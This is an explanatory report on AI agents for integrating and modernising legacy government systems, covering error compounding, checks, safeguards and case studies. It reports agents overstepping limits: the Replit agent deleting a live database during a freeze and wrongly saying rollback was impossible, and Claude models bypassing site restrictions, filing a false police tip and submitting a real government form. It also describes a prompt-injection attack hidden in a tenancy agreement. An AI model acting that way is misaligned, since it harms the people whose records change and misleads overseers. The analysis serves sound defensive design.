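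Agents that edit documents make a similar mistake. In a test from *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), an office agent changed a rule so that flights delayed by 15 minutes or more counted as late, but it left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time elsewhere in the document. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models update the statements in a scientific paper that depend on a changed fact. The best system missed about 30% of the hard ones.

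A changed file format can also go unnoticed. Suppose the register's office starts writing some dates as month-day-year, while the link still expects day-month-year. In a 365-day year, the 221 dates that fall after the 12th of a month fail validation because no month has a number above 12. Another 12 dates, such as 3 March, are the same either way. The remaining 132, or 36% of the year, pass validation but are read as the wrong date.

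If the whole file changed, most records would fail and the run would stop. But suppose only records from one new office use the new order, and they make up ten of a night's 1,000 records. About six fail and go to a clerk, too few to reach the 2% limit that stops the run, and about four enter the benefits system with the wrong birthday.

Tests should catch many of these faults, but an agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both, as in the example of the live-in carer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how well agents check their own work. They took 280 series of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and gave them, one change at a time, to agents built on ten different models. Each agent could write and run its own tests before submitting. The researchers then ran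 hidden tests based on the original developers' work.

The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting wrong code. Having a second model review the code was not much better. When asked whether a finished change was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, on a set where half the changes were correct. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

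### The Veterans Affairs contract script

In June 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a script that used a language model to flag US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts for cancellation. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the script for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

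In the script's first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. According to ProPublica's analysis of the code and prompts, the model received only the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each document in both passes. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

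The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. A public database already held the correct values. A list of the most common values would have exposed the problem at once, since 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have the same price. The values also added up to more than $37 billion, a total that someone could have compared with the database.

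For one contract, the model marked every field "not found" but still labeled the contract munchable, assuming it covered administrative services. It was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Like the function that returns one adult when the register is down, the prompt allowed a definite answer when the data was missing. ProPublica also found that the only clarifications added to the prompt in response to past errors were about contracts the model had failed to flag. Nobody seems to have added corrections for contracts it had flagged wrongly.

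The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. He said the department terminated no contracts without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also said VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The department said its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times.

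ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not establish that the script caused the cancellations, because the department was cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived and has not published its reasons. Many employees could not tell who made the final decisions. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

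Reviewers could correct the contract values relatively easily by looking them up. They found it harder to correct the judgement that a service was unnecessary, because they had to know what the service did. The script also gave no sign that it had read only the first few pages.

### Corruption during long delegated tasks

An agent that edits the same records repeatedly can add a new error each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. To detect damage without writing a correct answer for every task, they used reversible edits. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, and a fresh session merges them back in date order. If both steps are correct, the result has the same content as the original.

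The researchers chained ten of these round trips, 20 edits in total, and tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. For each field, they wrote software that compares content and ignores harmless differences, such as 200 g of butter versus 0.2 kg. The table gives the average similarity to the original, in percent, for some of the models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
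|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Most round trips changed little, but a few lost ten points or more and accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Someone who inspected only the first few edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

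Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it. Counting the records would reveal a deletion but not a changed amount. Four of the models did six points worse on average when given tools for running code and editing files, although the setup was basic.

Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. An agency would therefore do better to use an agent at build time, to write a Python program that converts the records, than to have a model rewrite the records directly.

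Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the experiment as a stress test and notes that working products add checks that can reduce the damage. The models tested are no longer the best available. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% over 16 months of releases, so current models may well do much better on the same test.

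The problem persists in more recent tests of other kinds of work. Wu and Wu gave three office agents, including OpenAI's Codex, 50 hard tasks that each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. The agents returned files that opened normally in 92% to 100% of cases, but none of the 150 results met every requirement. The automatic checks were strict and may have rejected some acceptable edits, so some of the files may still have been usable.

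In an easier task, an agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The number was correct that day, but it would not update when the underlying data changed.

Cuadron and Gupta's experiment included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents completed about 95% of changes when each change started from correct code. When they had to build on their own earlier work, only 51% of the 20-change series ended with every hidden test passing, and 39% had no failure along the way. If failures were independent, about 36% of the series (0.95²⁰) would have no failures, which is close to the observed 39%.

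Changes that built on a mistake failed about twice as often, and the agents seldom fixed the mistake afterwards. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, similarly found that failures usually start early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

When the researchers answered each wrong submission with only the message "verification failed" and allowed one repair, the share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. But repairs also broke code that had been working, and the share of series where this happened rose by three to nine percentage points. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating the message.

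### What a random sample can find

Agencies often check a new system by having staff inspect a random sample of records. Suppose a conversion program gets one record in 1,000 wrong. In a file of five million records, 5,000 are wrong. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the size of the sample, the probability of finding at least one error is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 is wrong, an agency that checks a random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. It would need to check about 3,000 records to raise that chance to 95%.

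The calculation assumes that staff recognise every wrong record they see. If they recognise only half, which is plausible when the values look normal, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 500 falls to about 22%. Even if a perfect inspection of 500 records finds no errors, the agency can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows up to about 30,000 wrong records in the file.

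A sample is much more likely to catch errors when staff know where to look. Suppose all 5,000 errors affect the 20,000 residents who live with a carer. One in four records in that group is wrong, so a sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one error. Agencies can take a small sample from each status code, age group and branch of the program instead of one large sample from the whole file. This still misses groups that nobody thought to separate, and the register may not record who is a carer.

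### Checks that cover more records

Reconciliation of totals compares counts and sums on both sides of a transfer. If the register sends 1,000 changes, the changes the link writes and those it sends to clerks must add up to 1,000. The total the benefits system orders must also match the total the bank pays. This check covers every record with little effort and is good at finding lost records, duplicates and many partial writes.

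Reconciliation misses errors that leave the totals unchanged, such as Robodebt's averaged incomes or two residents receiving each other's payments. Separate totals for each office, status code and age group make it less likely that errors will cancel out, but they won't reveal a wrong value that both systems share.

An agency can check individual results by running the old and new code on the same past cases and examining every difference. Ahmed and Galib describe a real telecommunications program whose translation compiled but dropped a 15-year-old exemption for suspended accounts. Running both versions on old orders from suspended accounts would have revealed the omission.

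Tests of the new program should take their expected results from the old program. Ahmed and Galib's system instead derives them from its graph of operations, to avoid testing a translation against itself. But if the model overlooks a rule in the old code, the rule will be missing from both the new program and its tests.

An agency can repeat this comparison without affecting anyone, and can add invented cases, such as a resident aged 104 with no known birthday. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a guide to checking agents' work, recommends using data with the same volume and mix of cases as the real workload. The comparison still does not test combinations that nobody included, and it usually does not reproduce late files or lost connections. Where an integration program replaces manual typing, there is no old code to run, so the agency has to compare the program's results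 with what clerks entered.

In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same real cases, and staff investigate any differences while the agency keeps using the old system's results. This tests the new program with real files, delays and failures. In the heating example, comparing the clerks' entries with the new link's counts would reveal the unwritten exception before anyone lost money.

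The run has to be long enough to include rare cases. If a kind of case occurs once in 50,000 records and the systems process 1,000 a night, a 30-night run has only about a 45% chance of including one. A run in spring will also miss the recalculation every January. The agency can add some of these cases by hand, but only if someone knows about them.

A parallel run can also preserve the old system's errors. If the new program copies the old benefits program's unlawful rounding of part-months, the two systems agree and the check misses the error. If the new program follows the law, every affected payment appears as a difference. A team trying to eliminate differences may then change the correct program to match the wrong one, and an agent with the same goal could do this very quickly. Staff therefore need to record, for each kind of difference, which system was right and why.

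Staged release limits the harm from errors that remain. The agency first uses the new program for a small group, then extends it to more people if the results are good. If the program makes an error in one of every 1,000 records, a release covering 1% of five million records affects 50 people instead of 5,000. Cuadron and Gupta's results support checking each stage before building on it.

The first group should include unusual cases, because the agency may learn little about the other offices from a trial in the one with the simplest records. Even a well-chosen group will not reveal errors that take a year to appear. The agency also needs a way to restore the old values if it has to undo the change.

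Complaints can reveal mistakes that none of the planned checks covered, because claimants know facts about their own lives that are not in the records. But complaints reveal some errors more often than others, because people who receive too little are more likely to complain than people who receive too much, and someone who has never heard of the heating supplement will not ask why it is missing.

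If the program underpays 2,500 people and one in ten complains, 50 offices will receive 250 complaints over a year. That is an average of five each, which may look like the usual number. If staff record the rule and program version behind each disputed payment, a central team can see that the complaints have a common cause. Someone must also have the authority to stop the program.

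## Agents that act directly on live systems

When an agent works at run time, there may be no program to correct and rerun after a mistake, and the agent's changes may already have triggered payments and letters. The agent also has to handle failures in the middle of a job, and it may respond differently each time. With fixed code, programmers choose the response to such failures in advance and can test it by deliberately cutting the connection.

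### A change of address in three systems

Suppose a resident moves to another town and reports the move on one online form. He pays tax, receives a housing benefit and holds a food stall licence, so an agent has to update three systems at three agencies.

| Time | Event | Tax | Benefits | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | The agent reads the form | Old address | Old address | Old address |
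| 10:00 | The tax system accepts the change | New | Old | Old |
| 10:01 | The benefits system does not reply | New | Old or new | Old |

When no reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the benefits system never received the update or made the change and lost the connection before replying. If the agent gives up, the benefits record may stay out of date, and if it tries again, it may make the change twice. A second attempt does no harm if the system replaces one address with another. But if the system adds a new entry for each move and pays a €300 moving grant with every entry, making the change twice would pay Tomas €600.

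The usual remedy is to give each change a unique number and have the receiving system ignore any number it has already processed, so the agent can retry safely. But an old system may have nowhere to store these numbers. The agent could instead check Tomas's record before retrying, which works if the system shows changes immediately. If the system collects changes during the day and applies them at night, the record will show the old address until morning, and an agent that relies on it will order a second grant.

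Now suppose the benefits system does reply, but rejects the change because a caseworker has locked the file. The agent could undo the tax update by writing the old address back. By then, the tax system may have transferred Tomas's file to another district office and posted a letter to his new home, and restoring the old address would not reverse either action. If a clerk had corrected the flat number at 10:05, restoring the old address at 10:10 would also erase that correction. The agent should therefore restore the old value only if the record still holds exactly what the agent wrote.

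Undoing the tax update would be a mistake anyway, because Tomas has moved. It would be better to leave the tax record alone, update the licence and put the benefits change in a queue for the caseworker. Some changes, though, have to succeed or fail together. If an agent cancels a licence in one system and a second system fails to issue the replacement, the holder can't legally trade. Someone who knows the services has to decide which changes belong together, preferably before the first failure.

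Two-phase commit lets several databases either all complete a change or all discard it. A coordinating program has each database prepare the change without making it final. If every database confirms that it can complete the change, the coordinator has them all do so, and if any cannot, they all discard it. Some mainframe databases support this, but a system that accepts only a nightly file or typing on a screen usually gives other programs no way to hold a change in that unfinished state. The records also stay locked while the databases wait for one another, and a tax office may reasonably refuse to let a licensing agency's software lock its records.

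Partial updates will be common enough to need a plan. If each update succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and the agent stops at the first failure, the share of cases that leave the three systems in disagreement is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 2%

The first term covers failures at the benefits system and the second those at licensing. At 1,000 moves a night, about 20 people a night would end up with two official addresses.

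### Access, hidden instructions and speed

An agent needs an account to update a record. The most limited account an old system offers may be a caseworker's, which might give access to every resident's file and allow changes to bank details, even if the agent only needs to update one field in one file. Training, colleagues and the risk of dismissal restrain a person with that much access. An agent's mistakes can affect anything the account can access.

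Documents can also carry instructions. Suppose the agent reads a tenancy agreement to confirm Tomas's new address, and someone has hidden a sentence in it telling the agent to change his bank account as well. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its task and the document as text, and has no fully reliable way to separate the agency's instructions from a stranger's. Filters and training reduce the risk, and if they fail, this particular attack is still blocked when the agent's system account doesn't have permission to change bank details.

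Speed multiplies ordinary mistakes. If *v* is the number of changes per hour, *e* the share that are wrong and *t* the hours until someone notices, the number of wrong records is

*W* = *vet*

A clerk who misunderstands a rule that affects one case in 20 and makes 60 changes a day gets three records wrong before a colleague notices the next morning. An agent that misunderstands the same rule and makes 1,000 changes an hour for 15 hours gets 750 wrong.

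### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

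When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, had panicked when queries came back empty and had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". A model can produce a plausible account of its actions without having any record of what caused them, so this reply may not explain the deletion. The agent was also wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that "the rollback did work". An agency in the same position should inspect the database and its backups before relying on what the agent says about them.

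Replit's rollback, as described in The Stack, restores the whole development environment, including the database. That suits one person's experiment, but a benefits agency that restored yesterday's database would also erase everything its staff had correctly entered today.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most useful of these for an agency, because the freeze had been an instruction that the agent was still technically able to break.

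### Anthropic's agents on government websites

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, though no government had employed the agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

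Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Legacy integration will produce many such tasks. For example, Tomas's change of address is impossible while the benefits file is locked, and an agent that looks for another way in could do more harm than one that gives up.

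In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent an invented tip about a possible sighting through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It did this on July 18 while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes Anthropic's report acknowledging this gap. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but the police would have had no way to know that.

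The tip went to spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it, so faster reporting alone would have saved at most nine days. An error by an agency's own agent would be harder to notice in one respect, because the agent would write to the records through a valid account and no spam filter would block it.

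Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The suspension had previously covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also added measures to detect and block these actions, and they stopped every reported case when the company tested them. This is reassuring about the known cases but is weaker evidence that the measures would stop new kinds. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said the same day that AI companies must now notify affected parties.

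The report doesn't give a rate, so it can't tell an agency how often an agent would do this in its own offices.

### Protections outside the agent

An agency can start by giving the agent read-only access. For a few weeks, the agent could propose address changes while clerks continue to make them, and staff could compare the two. This resembles a parallel run. The agent can't alter anyone's records, although it will still see personal data. The trial won't show how the agent handles a failed update, because the agent makes no updates.

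The next safeguard is to give the agent narrow permissions. If the old system offers only accounts with broad permissions, programmers can put a small fixed program between it and the agent. That program holds the password, which the agent never sees, and accepts only requests to change the address of the person in the current case. It can also number each request, record which ones it has sent and follow fixed rules for retries, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to do after a time-out.

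An agency can rehearse these failures on a test copy, but the copy needs to be sealed off from the real system. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, a research model was told to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. A test computer with no connection to the live site would have made this impossible.

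A transaction limit caps how many changes an agent can make before a person checks them. With a limit of 200 changes and the same misunderstanding as before, the expected number of wrong records falls from 750 to 10, provided the person checking the batch spots the problem. If staff check 60 of the 200 at random and recognise any error they see, they have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. The agency can also cap amounts, for example by blocking any change that raises a payment by more than €100. A low limit slows the work, so the agency might raise it as results come in.

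Some steps, such as paying out money or sending a legal notice, need a person's approval because they can't be undone. These steps aren't always obvious. A change of address, for example, can look reversible even though it triggers a grant and a letter. If the agency requires approval for every step, reviewers may start to approve by habit.

The receiving system should also enforce the approval. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. If the system holds every submission until an official releases it, an agent that misjudges which step is final will waste only the official's time.

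Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, which in practice means disabling its account. They also need a way to handle unfinished work. If someone disables the account at 10:01, the agent has already updated Tomas's tax record but not his licence. Staff can use a log of completed and pending steps, kept outside the agent's control, to identify which cases to finish by hand.

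### How much redesign this takes

The city of Boston has started by letting AI agents search and query its open data, including property records, building permits and pothole reports, through a server based on the Model Context Protocol. MCP Market's *Boston Core*, a listing of the software, describes the access as read-only. The city's chief information officer, Santiago Garces, chose open data as a testing ground because it is already public, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data*. Garces is giving city employees access once they complete training in responsible AI, and plans to open the server to the public later, according to StateScoop's *Boston’s CIO wants the public*.

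The Burnes Center at Northeastern University notes that governments did not design their websites for agents, which now scrape pages and guess. It warns that agents could reserve scarce services, submit fraudulent requests or overwhelm a site with traffic. Boston aims to reduce these risks, as well as add convenience, by giving agents a controlled route instead of blocking them all.

This has required almost no process redesign. The server sits on top of the existing data portal, and the offices that issue permits can carry on as before. But the experiment avoids the hard parts of Tomas's case, because a wrong answer about a permit doesn't change any records. To let agents submit applications, the city would need to know whom each agent represents. Garces says in Civic Roundtable's *Spotlight on Service* that Boston is building a reusable digital identity for residents and has launched a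 first version for vendors. The identity system changes both the city's software and how people deal with the city.

The *Technical Step-by-Step Implementation Guide* from GovStack, an international initiative that publishes specifications for digital government services, requires each service to handle exactly one capability, which its designers should be able to describe without using the word "and". Fields with a limited set of values must list them, so that an agent can't invent a status such as "Partially_OK". Error messages must identify the field that caused the problem in a form software can read, so that an agent can correct a badly formatted phone number and retry without involving a person.

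Under the guide, agencies can keep their old systems at first and add an adapter, a program that translates between the old system and the new interface. They can then replace the functions behind it one at a time. For a simple update, this changes the software but not the office's procedures. However, publishing the register's status codes as a list of permitted values would leave M just as ambiguous unless the office also changed what its clerks record.

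Automatic retries also need more care than the guide gives them. Correcting the format of a phone number is safe, but an agent could get past an error about a missing date of birth by entering a placeholder. When the benefits system doesn't reply, the agent has no error message to read. None of the guide's five steps explains how to undo a change that one system has accepted and another has rejected.

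The one-capability rule would split Tomas's move into three services, since nobody can describe the whole job without "and". Each agency would clearly own its record, but the agent would still have to coordinate the services. The guide's requirement for events suggests an alternative. The population register could send out a notice that Tomas's address has changed, without including the address, and each of the other systems would log in and fetch it. A system that was down at 10:01 could fetch the address an hour later, and no agent would need permission to write to all three systems.

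That would remove much of the danger, but it would also mean redesigning the process. The agencies would have to accept the register as the source for addresses and stop asking residents for them separately. They would also have to agree on which address they mean. The tax office may need Tomas's legal residence, while the licensing office wants to know where he parks the food stall.

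## What governments report from real projects

The Canadian province of Alberta has used AI on its own software much more extensively than Boston has, and has published many of the results. Its Ministry of Technology and Innovation runs about 1,280 applications for all 27 provincial ministries. Since 2025, ministry staff have used agents to review the code of existing systems, and a small team with AI tools has replaced two systems for managing public property and construction. The ministry also plans to merge 185 applications into 16.

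The review only analysed old software, the small team replaced it, and the merger was still mostly a plan in July 2026, although the government's publicity tends to present all three as one success. None of the work was mainly about connecting old systems, so it is only indirect evidence on the claim about integration.

### Reviewing 466 million lines of code

The Government of Alberta announced in *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026) that agents reviewed more than 466 million lines of code in about 20 hours. Anthropic, which supplies the models, describes the method in its case study *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). About 50 agents worked in parallel. A rules engine first flagged known patterns of weakness in each collection of code. An agent then reviewed the flags and cited the exact file and line of each finding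 so that developers could check it.

This is about 6,500 lines a second. The description suggests that the rules engine covered all the code and the models were used mainly on the flagged passages. If so, no model determined what every program does. The ministry estimates that a similar review could otherwise have taken about 6.5 years, but the case study doesn't give the team's size. One person working ordinary hours for 6.5 years would have to read about 40,000 lines an hour, so the estimate must assume many people or other software.

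The case study also leaves out how many weaknesses the agents found, how many of their reports were false alarms and how many real weaknesses they missed. Suppose the agents reported 50,000 problems and an engineer needed 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 12,500 hours, or about seven people working for a year, and if most of the reports were wrong, the agency would waste most of that time. Anthropic does report that the agents found problems that conventional scanners had missed, which is useful even if there were many false alarms.

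Claude could often write and test a repair as well. If a system had no suitable tests, Claude wrote them first. Glubish, Alberta's technology minister, told a legislative committee that the ministry's AI tools design patches automatically (*Standing Committee on Alberta's Economic Future*, 2026). According to Anthropic, engineers still reviewed and approved every patch before release. How carefully they reviewed the patches matters a great deal, because in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting wrong code.

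The ministry now uses specialised agents to review applications continuously. One probes an application from outside, as an attacker would. Another compares the application's defences with an international security standard and writes a repair plan. Each pass covers about 95 security controls.

Apart from the repairs, the code review left the old systems and office procedures unchanged. It supports the idea that agents can read old code on a large scale, but security weaknesses often have a recognisable pattern. An unwritten exception, such as the one for live-in carers, may leave no trace in the code.

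Alberta's modernisation work also provides little evidence about messy personal records. Janak Alford, the ministry's deputy minister, told the Canadian advisory firm Info-Tech in an interview, *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*, that the work had given AI no access to personal or health data. He expects this to change as Alberta gets more computing capacity under Canadian control.

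### Replacing two property systems

The PRISM project began in June 2025 and serves Alberta's Ministry of Infrastructure. One of the ministry's old systems tracked about 4,000 properties and other assets worth roughly C$12 billion. The other tracked budgets and schedules for more than 500 construction projects. Some employees spent all their working time copying information from one part of the old software to another. Three attempts to replace the systems had failed since 2016, as Glubish explains in *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”*

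Both new systems are in daily use by 643 employees, and the team releases improvements every two weeks. PRISM was not finished when Glubish wrote. The team still had to replace the last spreadsheets used for construction finance and had found two more legacy systems to retire.

The most distinctive use of AI was at the start of the project. Infrastructure staff had recorded more than 50 hours of video of themselves using the old systems. Google's Gemini analysed images from the videos and produced lists of requirements, descriptions of how users move between screens, and data models, which describe what information a system holds and how it is organised. This took minutes and cost about one cent per image. At one image for every ten seconds of video, 50 hours would cost about C$180.

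Developers also used AI to study the old code, draft designs and do routine programming. They could sometimes build a working prototype within hours or change one during a call with its future users.

Experienced staff designed the product, learned how the ministry worked and checked that the software matched it. They also had to write some parts themselves. Team leader Cohen McLeod said they would be ahead of schedule and "then hit something that we just have to do by hand". Glubish doesn't identify those parts. Another agency would probably learn more from a list of them than from the total saving.

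PRISM changed the old process by putting information from separate spreadsheets and systems in one place, and the employees who had copied data moved to other work. The team is redesigning the process in small steps. More than 170 staff choose to attend meetings about the project every two weeks, and the team usually deals with a reported problem within two weeks. If AI makes it this cheap to replace software and change the work at the same time, agencies have less reason to keep an awkward process and build around it.

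Errors in PRISM are also less urgent to fix than errors in a benefits system. An official can usually wait two weeks for a corrected building record, but a pensioner may need a missing payment the same day.

### What the PRISM savings compare

The C$54 million estimate covered only the property system. Thirteen companies had bid for the work. The initial cost was about C$19 million, and customisation, data migration and implementation over four years made up the rest. Glubish guessed from experience that such a project would end up costing more than C$100 million.

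After ten months, the PRISM team had spent C$858,000 on both systems. It was spending about C$118,000 a month and expected to spend about C$2.64 million in total. The numbers differ in later accounts, including Hemmadi's *Alberta wants to be a model for government AI* (2026) and BetaKit's *Alberta’s AI push is rewriting the rules for government contractors*.

| Account | Outside price | Time | PRISM |
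|---|---|---|---|
| Glubish | About C$54 million | Four years | C$858,000 after ten months; C$2.64 million expected |
| Hemmadi | C$52 million | Three years | C$2.5 million over ten months |
| BetaKit | C$54 million, described as the lowest bid | Three years | C$2.5 million in less than a year |

The C$2.5 million in the later accounts seems to be the forecast for the finished project. At its usual monthly rate, the team would have spent only about C$1.2 million by July, when Hemmadi's article appeared. At that rate, the remaining C$1.78 million in the original forecast would last about 15 months, so the whole project would take a little over two years. The team put working systems into service in less than a year, but had not completed the project for C$2.5 million in that time.

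It is also unclear which costs the forecast includes. Glubish names eight people from the technology ministry and 16 from Infrastructure who worked on PRISM. C$118,000 a month is about C$14,750 for each of the eight, which could plausibly cover their pay, but less than C$5,000 each for all 24, so the forecast probably leaves out much of the time Infrastructure staff spent. Glubish doesn't say whether the total includes years of maintenance, which an agency would need to know before comparing it with a supplier's price.

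Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. If PRISM cost five times its forecast, the total would be C$13.2 million, still less than a quarter of the estimate for one system.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI. Glubish explains that suppliers charge more when requirements are vague, because they take on the risk of misunderstanding them. PRISM's developers worked for the same government as their users and could ask them what they meant, so a similar team without AI might also have cost much less than the consultants. Alberta had no such team to compare with PRISM.

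### Merging 185 applications into 16

In the main text of its announcement, the Government of Alberta describes a plan to replace 185 ageing systems in one ministry, but in a list of facts below, it describes the replacement as already under way. Anthropic's case study, published the same day, also describes the merger as a plan, in which Claude Code would analyse the applications and combine them into 16 reusable ones.

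Alford's more ambitious goal is for agents to break about 200 applications in a ministry into 16,000 components and rebuild everything in a week. Staff would then check whether the result was 99% compliant, with all its functions, rules and screens complete. If they didn't like it, they would throw it away, improve the specification and try again the following week. He thinks this is achievable with current technology, but it remains a goal.

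Quick attempts would help, because a government could discard a bad result without losing years of work. But staff would first have to recognise that the result was bad. If 1% of the 16,000 components were wrong, staff would have to find 160 faulty components, and testing all 16,000 against rare cases could take much longer than the rebuild.

The merger would also require redesigning processes. Each new application would replace about 12 old ones on average. For example, one grant programme might count a student living away from home as part of the household while another does not. A shared application can keep both rules, which preserves some of the old complexity, or officials can agree on one rule and perhaps change the law.

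In the interview, Alford says that removing unnecessary manual tasks may mean re-engineering the process, and he doesn't argue that agents make such redesign unnecessary. His example is a rural energy rebate for which people post a paper form and staff retype it into a 25-year-old system. He says there is no reason to do that work.

Anthropic reports that staff rebuilt a smaller system, a subsidy portal, in as little as four to five days, while the original took five months to build in Java about 25 years earlier. In Info-Tech's interview, Alford describes what appears to be the same project and adds that the developer who rebuilt the portal had also written the original.

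He therefore already knew the rules, the reasons for them and probably many of the exceptions. The original five months may have included learning them. The result is impressive, but it is close to the best case for a legacy system, since most agencies can't ask the original programmer. Alford says the developer did it "for kicks" during training and doesn't say whether the new version went into service.

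Alberta's target for all its systems is even more demanding. The government estimates that conventional modernisation would cost about C$2 billion and take more than a century. It wants to cut the cost by 95%, to about C$100 million, and Hemmadi reports that it expects to finish in four years. C$100 million is about C$78,000 for each of the 1,280 applications.

PRISM is expected to cost about C$1.32 million per system. At that price, 1,280 systems would cost almost C$1.7 billion, not much less than the conventional estimate. The total could be lower, because PRISM's systems are probably much larger than average and merging applications would reduce the number to build. Still, the PRISM result alone isn't enough evidence that Alberta can modernise everything for 5% of the usual cost. Alford also gives an example closer to the target, in which the ministry built an application for about C$100,000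 after receiving a quote of up to C$1.9 million.

### Errors, outages and outside checks

Alford says AI is saving the ministry C$2 million a week and that it has already returned C$50 million to the province's Treasury Board. Neither he, Glubish, Anthropic nor the government's announcement reports how many defects users found in AI-assisted software, how often the software stopped working, or how many patches staff had to reverse. Fixing problems that users report with PRISM is part of the team's routine, so the ministry should be able to publish at least a count of them.

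According to Alford, software built with AI met 99% of government standards at its first release, compared with 40% for the ministry's human teams previously. The standards include rules on privacy, access control, data retention and the appearance of screens. Developers had to follow policy that would fill about a thousand pages, which the ministry turned into templates and instructions that agents could use.

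This is a sensible use of agents, since they can go through a long list of requirements every time without tiring. But a benefits program could meet every standard on privacy and accessibility and still pay the wrong amount. Alford also doesn't explain who measured compliance or whether the checks used the same templates as the agents. If the checks did, a mistake in a template could affect both the software and the check.

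The ministry has a policy of not tracking everything that AI touches, so comparing software written with and without AI may be difficult later. Alford compares such tracking to listing everything that staff have written in Word. Not tracking AI use is reasonable for emails, but for software that calculates payments, a record of which parts an agent wrote would let the ministry check whether those parts fail more often and quickly find similar code after discovering a mistake.

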